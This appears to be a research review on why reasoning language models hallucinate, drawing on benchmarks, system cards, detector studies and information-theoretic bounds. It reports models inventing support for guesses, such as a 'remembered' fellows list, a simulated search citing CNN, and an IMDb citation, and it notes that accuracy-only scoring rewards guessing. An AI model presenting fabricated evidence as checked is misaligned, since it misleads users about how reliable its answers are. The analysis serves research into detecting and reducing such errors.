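When someone asks about an invented term, the right response is to say that it doesn't seem to exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that didn't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that treat the invented thing as real.

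The table shows the rates for some of the models on 1,060 invented terms. The questions asked whether the term existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it came from.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
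| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

gpt-oss-20b almost never accepted an invented term as real when asked directly whether it was, but it usually treated the term as real when the question assumed that it existed. The model could often recognise an invented term, but it usually didn't use that ability unless the question asked whether the term was real.

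Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. On the three questions that assumed a term was real, gpt-oss-20b at low effort and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than five of the six models in the main comparison group. But these models differ in much more than reasoning, and Gemma 3, an ordinary model, did worse than either. Qwen3-8B, which was in the comparison group, had one of the best results, and it was probably reasoning too, since it thinks by default.

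At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b often reached the token limit before answering, and Jung and Gonen calculated its rates only from the responses it finished. Its apparent improvement with more effort therefore may not contradict the 25-point rise in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found. The last column below shows how low the rate for all the questions would be if none of the unfinished responses had ended in a hallucination, and how high it would be if all of them had.

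| Question | Low effort | Medium effort, finished responses | Share finished at medium effort | Possible range at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% | 2% to 4% |
| Meaning | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% | 33% to 53% |
| Date | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% | 16% to 65% |
| Place | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 11% to 86% |

We can be confident of the improvement only for questions about meaning, where even the worst-case hallucination rate is slightly below the low-effort rate. For dates and places, too many responses are missing to tell whether the rate improved. At high effort, the model finished so few responses that Jung and Gonen didn't report a rate.

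Some models may have low hallucination rates simply because they often abstain. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B, which declined most often on invented concepts, also tended to decline more often on common real ones. Abstentions can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that declined to answer and found false or invented details about related topics in 17.2% of them. One correctly said that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a well-known accident, then described a made-up incident at Los Angeles airport.

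### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) drew attention to hallucination in reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the earlier model o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones.

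That explains only part of the increase if both figures are shares of all questions. In that case, o3 was wrong in 36% of its attempts and o1 in 25%, although the extra questions o3 attempted were probably harder. All three models reason before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning itself caused the errors. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI listed gpt-5-thinking as o3's successor and reported significant progress in reducing hallucinations.

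A newsletter by karozieminski gives hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. All were either preview versions or set to high thinking. Each rate is again a percentage of the responses that weren't correct, not of all questions.

Anthropic's recent system cards score models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. It got the remaining 27.0% wrong, which is 31% of the questions it attempted. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% of the same questions correctly.

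Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, without web access. If Mythos 5.1 never abstained, it got 78.5% of the questions right and 21.5% wrong. Any abstention would lower both figures, so it was wrong on at most 21.5% of the questions.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so roughly half of the additional answers must have been wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

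OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which people had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. But because the conversations were selected for earlier models' errors, the test could favour a new model that makes different mistakes. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult and don't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

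Astra's advantage was largest at very low reasoning settings, so Astra may depend less than GPT-5.6 Sol on long reasoning to avoid factual errors. However, the two models also differ in their training.

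## How does a chain of thought lead to a confident wrong answer?

A model can state a false fact in its chain of thought and base later steps on it, or invent support for an early guess. Reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer on a question it gets right with thinking off. These problems overlap, and the finished trace can make a wrong answer look well supported to both readers and error-detection software.

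### A false fact early in the trace

Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b about a video game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2*. The model dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, counted back correctly to 2014 and chose a game from that year. The wrong date had already ruled out *Borderlands 2* before the model invented details about the chosen game's villain.

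A model can make a false step even when it has the relevant fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) turned false steps into standalone questions and found that the model answered correctly in nearly 70% of cases. The preceding reasoning may have caused these errors. Some could also be ordinary variation, since a model that only half knows a fact may get it wrong once and right the next time.

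Gekhman and colleagues used their search-engine checks of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces to measure how false facts relate to final answers. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They excluded traces that had no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

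The checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it could have marked true but obscure facts as incorrect. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 labels by hand, ten of each kind, and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the "incorrect" labels were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no wrong labels about 6% of the time.

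A bigger problem is that hard questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. For example, 90 of 100 traces for an easy question might be free of false facts, but only 10 of 100 for a hard one. Suppose each trace has an 80% chance of a correct answer on the easy question and a 10% chance on the hard one, whether or not it contains a false fact. Across both questions, 73% of the clean traces would lead to correct answers, compared with 17% of those with false facts, even though the false facts had no effect on the answers.

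Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and dropped those where both groups were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If those lines pass through the origin, a question with 50% accuracy after clean traces would have 42% or 43% after hallucinated ones, a much smaller gap than the one between the pooled figures.

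Even this smaller gap may be partly noise, because random error in the clean-trace accuracies flattens the fitted line. Suppose every question had 10 clean traces and the true accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An ordinary fit would then give a slope of about 0.83 even if there were no effect. With 50 clean traces per question, it would give about 0.96.

The trace-selection test described earlier avoids this problem because it compares average accuracies. Leaving out the traces with false facts raised accuracy by 1.1 and 1.4 points. The full gap between clean and hallucinated traces must be larger, since the starting group already included the clean ones. So clean traces do seem to be more accurate than hallucinated ones on the same question, but probably only modestly.

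Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answer. In one attempt, the model might confuse two people with similar names, which could produce both the false facts and the wrong answer. The model could also reach the wrong answer first and then add false details that fit it.

A better test would change one fact in a trace and leave the rest alone. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) does this in maths by adding a plausible but false theorem to the trace. A language model writes the theorem as if the reasoning model were remembering it. Researchers could do the same with facts about people or places.

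In a related experiment, *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) used questions that link three facts and gave the model the correct answers to some or all of the intermediate questions. Confident errors became more common when the model got only some of these answers, but this effect disappeared when it got all three. The paper concludes that the model fills the missing links from its internal knowledge. This is better evidence of cause than the audit, though the experiment supplied true facts from outside and did not plant false ones in the model's own trace.

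### Invented support for an early guess

Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias, in which a model recalls or makes up details that support its first guess. They asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then answered "I don't know".

At high effort, the model tried several other years before writing "maybe in 2005". It suggested that his CV might list the award under that year, then claimed to remember a list of 2005 Fellows with his name on it. It then wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer. The correct year is 1993, but earlier in the trace the model had stated that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which ruled 1993 out. A false claim and a self-confirming guess can therefore contribute to the same error.

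Gemini 2.5 Flash made up its evidence more explicitly on the bail-bond question. It had no search tool, but the summary of its reasoning describes a "mental simulation" of a search. In that simulation, CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million, when the correct figure was $3,000.

To see whether the pattern was common, Zhao and colleagues measured where the wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The traces also repeated the wrong answer more often at high effort.

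Zhao and colleagues' finding that the wrong answer appears earlier at high effort holds only relative to the length of the trace. On SimpleQA, the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long as the low-effort ones, so the answer first appeared roughly three times as many tokens in. The share of the trace written after that point rose from about half at low effort to over four-fifths at high effort. This fits the idea that the model was building support for its guess, but a longer trace has more room for repetition anyway.

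They also looked only at wrong answers. A model that finds the right answer early and then keeps checking it could produce the same pattern. And they observed the traces without changing them, so they can't show that the invented details made the model commit to its answer. A direct test would be to remove those details, or insert a wrong guess near the start, and check whether the final answer changes.

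*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model's prior belief, B, can affect both parts of the equation for a trace and its answer:

P(r, a | q, B) = P(r | q, B) · P(a | q, r, B)

If gpt-oss-20b favoured 2005 from the start, the invented CV might be a result of that guess and not its cause. The low-effort trace never mentions 2005, which suggests that the guess arose during the longer trace, but one pair of traces is weak evidence.

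Studies of stated confidence give some evidence that longer thinking makes models surer of wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong at every reasoning depth. Going from low to high reasoning increased calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for a Claude model. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that larger thinking budgets worsened overconfidence when models judged how confident experts were in claims about climate and health.

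Other comparisons are more favourable to reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 settings, including on factual questions where their accuracy was similar. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces tended to come with lower accuracy but also lower confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Again, this may be because harder questions lead to longer traces. So reasoning may improve calibration overall, while extra reasoning on a question the model can't answer makes it too confident.

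### Replacing a correct answer

With thinking off, a Qwen3 model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, call this thinking-induced hallucination. (They are a different group from the one behind CARE.)

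They compared the two modes question by question on TriviaQA. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all questions. The last two are the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong.

| Qwen3 model | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 16% | 22% |
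| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 20% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 25% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 26% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 26% | 10% |

At every model size, thinking corrected more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones, with a net gain of 4.2 points for the 8B model. Larger models lost a smaller share of the answers they had got right. The 8B model's gain was smaller on Natural Questions, where thinking corrected 9.4% of its answers and spoiled 8.1%. On GSM8K maths problems, thinking corrected 6.0% and spoiled 0.9%.

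"Thinking-induced" is a strong term for these changes, because the models sampled their answers at random and some would change between two runs in the same mode. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each question right in a fifth of the set and never varied on the rest, 5% of all answers would go from right to wrong on a second run, and another 5% from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues don't report a same-mode comparison, so it's unclear how many of the lost answers were due to thinking. Their marking also counts abstentions as incorrect, so some of the "hallucinations" could be refusals to answer.

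They found many phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused" in the traces that led away from correct answers, and suggest that thinking amplifies uncertainty. But such phrases are common in traces generally. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from thinking models and 3% to 15% of those from comparable ordinary models. It would help to know whether the phrases are less common when thinking corrects an answer.

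The model can also reach the right answer in its trace and then give a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked answers at successive points in a trace and found that some went from correct to wrong as the reasoning continued. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) lists five reasons why thinking led to wrong answers. One is factual errors, and another is that the model reached the right conclusion in its reasoning but failed to give it as the final answer.

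### Using the direct answer as a reference

Wang and colleagues' remedy, MARGO, trains the model to improve on its own direct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this type samples several traces for a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. MARGO uses groups of eight, with six thinking responses and two direct ones. Leaving out a scaling step, each trace gets the score

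(R − μ_T) + (1 − α) × (μ_T − μ_N)

The trace's reward, R, is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, plus a small bonus for the right format. μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with thinking on and off, and α is the share of thinking responses, here 0.75. The first part compares the trace with other traces. The second part lowers its score if thinking does worse than answering directly.

Suppose all six traces give a wrong answer and both direct responses are right. In a group made up only of traces, every reward would equal the average of −1, so the model would learn nothing. In the mixed group, the direct responses raise the average to −0.5. The traces fall below it, so training makes that kind of trace less likely.

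The researchers trained on TriviaQA questions where the two modes had clearly different success rates over six attempts each. They then tested on six sets of factual questions, with these average accuracies:

| Training and mode | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, thinking off | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| No extra training, thinking on | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, thinking on | 23.3% | 27.9% |
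| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

MARGO did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, so the mixed groups seem to help. But they weren't enough by themselves, since training the 4B model on randomly chosen questions left its average almost unchanged at 22.9%. On the three sets analysed, MARGO also reduced the share of right answers that thinking turned wrong. Response length changed by about 5% at most, so the model hadn't simply stopped thinking.

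The gains on the hardest questions look uneven. The 8B model got 44 more questions right on SimpleQA Verified but only about 34 more on the full SimpleQA set, which is over four times as large. Corrections to the reference answers may explain part of the difference, but random variation probably contributed too.

It is also unclear whether MARGO reduces false statements. It gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing never has a lower expected reward than abstaining. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the trained models abstained. More correct answers could therefore come with more false ones, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash when thinking was enabled.

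MARGO didn't harm mathematical reasoning, and average maths scores rose by 0.5 points for the 4B model and 1.5 for the 8B model. This is relevant to the worry that better reasoning makes models less reliable about facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for evidence of this trade-off. They found no comparison under matched conditions which established that a specific change improved reasoning but made a model less reliable about facts.

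### Why these errors are harder to detect

A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is false. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors that need neither a search engine nor special training. (This Cheng group is separate from those behind EchoQA and the tests of worked maths examples.) They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%.

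The first experiments used multiple-choice questions, where the model's probability for each option can serve as a simple detector of wrong answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%, but AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. For a reasoning model based on Llama, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and AUROC fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. Both models became much more certain of their choices. The reasoning model's wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities before the reasoning trace, but after it they were about as probable as answers in general.

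The equation for a trace and its answer points to a possible explanation. Once the trace has settled on an answer, the model mostly has to repeat it. The answer's probability, P(a | q, r), then measures how well the answer fits that trace, and is little guide to whether another trace would have led to a different answer. A model could reach different answers in two attempts and assign each a probability close to 1.

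Cheng and colleagues then tested the eight detectors on three sets of factual questions and a set of news summaries. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B before and after adding a "think step by step" prompt, using text matching to mark the answers. The last column shows how often AUROC fell across all the models, prompts, datasets and marking methods in the paper's tables.

| Detector | What it measures | PopQA | TriviaQA | Share of comparisons that got worse |
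|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | the model's stated confidence | 76.8% → 65.1% | 64.4% → 59.4% | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | whether the model judges that its other responses support the answer | 65.3% → 54.4% | 77.2% → 69.3% | 71% |
| Sharpness | how concentrated the network's activity is on particular words in the context | 75.4% → 72.6% | 75.3% → 69.5% | 71% |
| Perplexity | how improbable the answer's tokens are | 75.4% → 72.9% | 75.6% → 69.9% | 67% |
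| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | whether other responses contradict the answer | 62.9% → 69.4% | 82.2% → 77.9% | 58% |
| LLM-Check, hidden score | variation among the hidden states within one response | 66.5% → 63.4% | 59.4% → 57.2% | 55% |
| EigenScore | how much several responses differ in meaning | 70.8% → 73.0% | 70.4% → 67.6% | 50% |
| LLM-Check, attention score | patterns in the model's attention | 57.6% → 60.6% | 55.1% → 56.9% | 43% |

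Cheng and colleagues report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Their tables contain only 726 comparisons, which would make the share 61%. Either figure is only modestly above the roughly 50% expected from random variation, so chain of thought doesn't consistently weaken detection.

The clearest losses were in the two methods that ask the model to assess its own answers. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" in its reasoning. The sources made a guess look as if it had been checked, as the CV did in the Mylopoulos example, and the model's stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

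Methods that compare several responses generally did better, because a new attempt can follow a different trace. For the Matthau question, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 responses in one test and 1 of 20 in another. Even so, with text matching, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT got worse in all 12 comparisons on TriviaQA, although it remained the best detector for Llama-3.1-8B there. The attention score got worse least often, but in the table it started only slightly above chance.

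Detection sometimes improved considerably. When the researchers graded TriviaQA answers by meaning, perplexity's AUROC for the reasoning model rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. On the HaluEval dataset, Verbalized Certainty rose from 63.4% to 75.9% for a Mistral model.

AUROC can also fall because chain of thought corrects the answers that a model was visibly unsure of, leaving the errors that were already harder to detect. This probably explains little of the loss for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. It could matter more on MMLU, where more than half of the errors disappeared. Testing the detectors on questions that the model got wrong both with and without chain of thought would show whether the reasoning made those same errors harder to detect.

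Reasoning can also reduce the number of missed errors even when it makes errors harder to detect. If a model makes 20 errors and a detector catches 70% of them, six are missed. If reasoning cuts the errors to 10 but the detector catches only half, five are missed. However, a larger share of the answers that pass the check may then seem convincing for the wrong reasons.

Newer detectors use the trace itself. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracks signs of error as they build up across steps, which it argues earlier methods overlook. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) slightly changes the model's hidden state at the end of the trace and treats an answer that changes easily as suspect. This approach may miss self-confirmed errors, because an answer that the trace has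 repeated many times could remain stable even if it is false.

Checking an answer against reliable evidence can make errors much easier to detect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had often learned individual facts about scientists but gave wrong answers to questions that depended on them. Detectors without outside evidence reached an AUROC of only 52.8% to 65.7%. A method that checked answers against the scientists' true profiles reached 98.7%, but it had facts the other detectors lacked.

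## Can more thinking supply a fact the model never learned?

More thinking can't recover a fact that nothing in the model's training data pointed to, because nothing the model writes while thinking depends on the true answer. But it is hard to tell whether a fact is missing, because a model that keeps answering wrongly may have learned the fact and fail to recall it. In that case, thinking can help.

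### Facts that follow no pattern

OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their co-authors, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 also couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets this right by spelling out the word. The extra steps help because the letters are in the question, but they can't supply a birthday the model never learned.

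The researchers call such answers arbitrary facts. In their definition, the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Knowing a thousand other birthdays therefore doesn't help predict Kalai's. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), described these as facts that no rule can determine. Few real facts are this arbitrary. A person's name, for example, gives clues about where they were born.

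### Why a model guesses anyway

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's paper argues that this stage leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. A date nearly always follows "She was born on", so the model learns to produce one whether or not it has seen the right date.

The paper estimates how often this happens from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample of text, many others probably don't appear at all. The bound is

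error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). δ is a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the correction terms are so large that the bound is useless.

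This applies to models straight after pretraining. Developers could then train a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage that by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". MARGO's reward has the same problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also argues that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

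The remedy in OpenAI's paper is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. At 75% it should be 3, though the paper lists 2.

### The most that thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues use arbitrary facts to prove a limit on what a fixed model can gain from thinking. Suppose the training data contain no evidence of Ann's birthday. Training would then produce the same model whether she was born on 3 July or 12 October. That model would write the same traces with the same probabilities, and would answer "3 July" equally often in both cases. Longer traces or a vote over many sampled answers wouldn't change this.

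To cover cases where the model has learned something, the proof uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Let A be the true answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes and R its final answer. They form a chain:

A → M → T → R

The true answer can affect the model through the training data. The model then produces the trace, and the trace determines the final answer, apart from any random choices. Neither of these later steps has any other access to the truth. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that information about the start of such a chain can't increase along the way:

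I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

So the final answer contains no more information about the truth than the trained model did. Four steps turn this into a limit on accuracy:

1. With m equally likely answers, the uncertainty about the right one is log m.
2. The model's answer removes at most I of that uncertainty, where I is now the information in the trained model. At least log m − I remains.
3. Someone who has seen the model's answer could remove the rest by learning whether it is right and, if it isn't, which answer is. The first is worth at most log 2. The second is worth at most log m and is needed only when the model is wrong.
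4. Therefore log m − I ≤ log 2 + Pr[error] × log m.

Rearranging gives a form of Fano's inequality:

Pr[error] ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday, m is 365. Using natural logarithms, log 365 is about 5.90 and log 2 is about 0.69. If the model has no information, I = 0 and the error rate is at least 1 − 0.69/5.90, or about 88%. If I = 2, the error rate is at least 1 − 2.69/5.90, or about 54%.

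These figures are lower limits, and the first is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time. The gap comes from rounding up in step 3. With exact values, the inequality also gives 99.7% for a model that always names a date.

At I = 2 the rounding hardly matters, but the real error rate could still be far above 54%, depending on how the information is spread across birthdays. It could narrow each birthday down to about 49 equally likely dates, and the best guess would then be wrong 98% of the time. Or the model could know the exact date for about a third of birthdays and nothing about the others, and be wrong about 66% of the time. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate I for any real model, so the bound can't be used to predict where accuracy will stop rising, though it explains why it might.

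The bound is also weaker when some answers are more likely than others, because the uncertainty in step 1 is then smaller than log m. If one of 365 possible answers is right 90% of the time, a model can be 90% accurate by always guessing that answer, without knowing anything about the particular case.

### The bound doesn't predict abstention

The error in this bound includes "I don't know", so it limits accuracy and not hallucination directly. Zhao and colleagues derive a second version for false answers:

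share answered wrongly ≥ share attempted − (I + log 2) / log m

For birthdays with I = 0, the last term is about 12%. A model that always answers must therefore be wrong at least 88% of the time, and one that answers half the questions must give wrong answers to at least 38% of all the questions. A model that always abstains makes no false statements, however little it knows. According to OpenAI's summary of its paper, no amount of reasoning will bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

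The theory alone therefore doesn't predict that longer thinking increases hallucination. That conclusion also depends on the experimental finding that some models attempt more questions when they think for longer.

### Facts a model has stored but can't reach

The pass@k gains that Gekhman and colleagues found don't contradict the bound, which limits the information in the weights but not how easily a model can use it. In Shannon's theory of information, anyone who has the number 2,021 already has its prime factors, 43 and 47, because the number determines them. In practice, someone has to work them out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this mismatch to the theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise argues that more computation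 can improve access to information without exceeding the overall limit.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a model had the facts but too few thinking tokens to use them. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, the model got as far as her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the 1960s and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

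*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to estimate how many a model has stored and how many are absent. Calderon and colleagues give the model the text preceding a fact, with thinking off, and collect eight responses. They count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses supply it. A fact counts as recalled only if it passes the same threshold on all four questions about it, two in each direction.

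The table shows the results for seven of the 13 models. Only GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models needed a prompt to think.

| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, not recalled | Absent, answered with thinking | Absent, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
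| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

Thinking helped much more with stored facts than with absent ones. It recovered 64% of the stored facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly, but only 17% of the absent ones. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 21% and 2%. The successes on absent facts could be educated guesses or inferences from related facts, since real facts aren't fully arbitrary. The storage test may also have missed some facts that the model had learned.

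Prompting an ordinary model to think seems less effective than training it to reason. With chain of thought, the larger Gemma models were more likely to be correct at least once in eight answers, but less likely to be correct consistently. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recalling stored facts may depend on training for reasoning, but they acknowledge that the model families also differ in size and data.

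The table probably understates how much is missing in general, because its facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training. Wikipedia also omits facts such as a stranger's birthday. The text before each fact contains clues too, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. But the strict recall test makes recall look worse than it would to someone asking a single question. In the largest models, 40% to 50% of the failures without thinking were on the reverse questions only.

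These results make it harder to interpret Zhao and colleagues' finding that accuracy stayed flat with longer thinking. The researchers suggest that a modest amount of thinking retrieves the facts a model has, and that the rest are absent or only weakly represented. But GPT-5 couldn't recall 12.2% of the Wikipedia facts even with thinking, although it had stored them, so accuracy can level off before a model has used everything it knows. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a fact is absent either, since the training by Yang, Zang and colleagues brought out some answers that had never appeared in 128 attempts.

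### Adding a search tool

A search tool gives the model another source of information, so the trained model no longer sets the limit. The chain becomes

A → (M, O) → T → R

where O is the outside source. More thinking can then raise accuracy by finding and using evidence that was never in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions designed to require difficult searches. One question asks for the name of an animated film from the 1980s. The clues are that a 2023 article discussed the film's allegorical theme and that the article's author shares a name with someone who won an architecture medal.

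| Setting | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| With search, as thinking increased | 41.2% → 53.0% | 16.6% → 8.0% |
| Without search, as thinking increased | no change | up by more than 10 points |

Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve the model's accuracy. With search, the model attempted about the same share of questions at both ends of the reasoning range (58% and 61%), but its error rate per attempt fell from about 29% to 13%. Hallucination therefore fell because the model answered more accurately, not because it abstained more often.

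The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because a model that works for longer may also run more searches and read more documents. It also covers only one model, and its questions require combining several clues, so they test more than recall. OpenAI's paper points out that tests giving no credit for abstaining still reward guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

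## Do gains from prompting show better reasoning?

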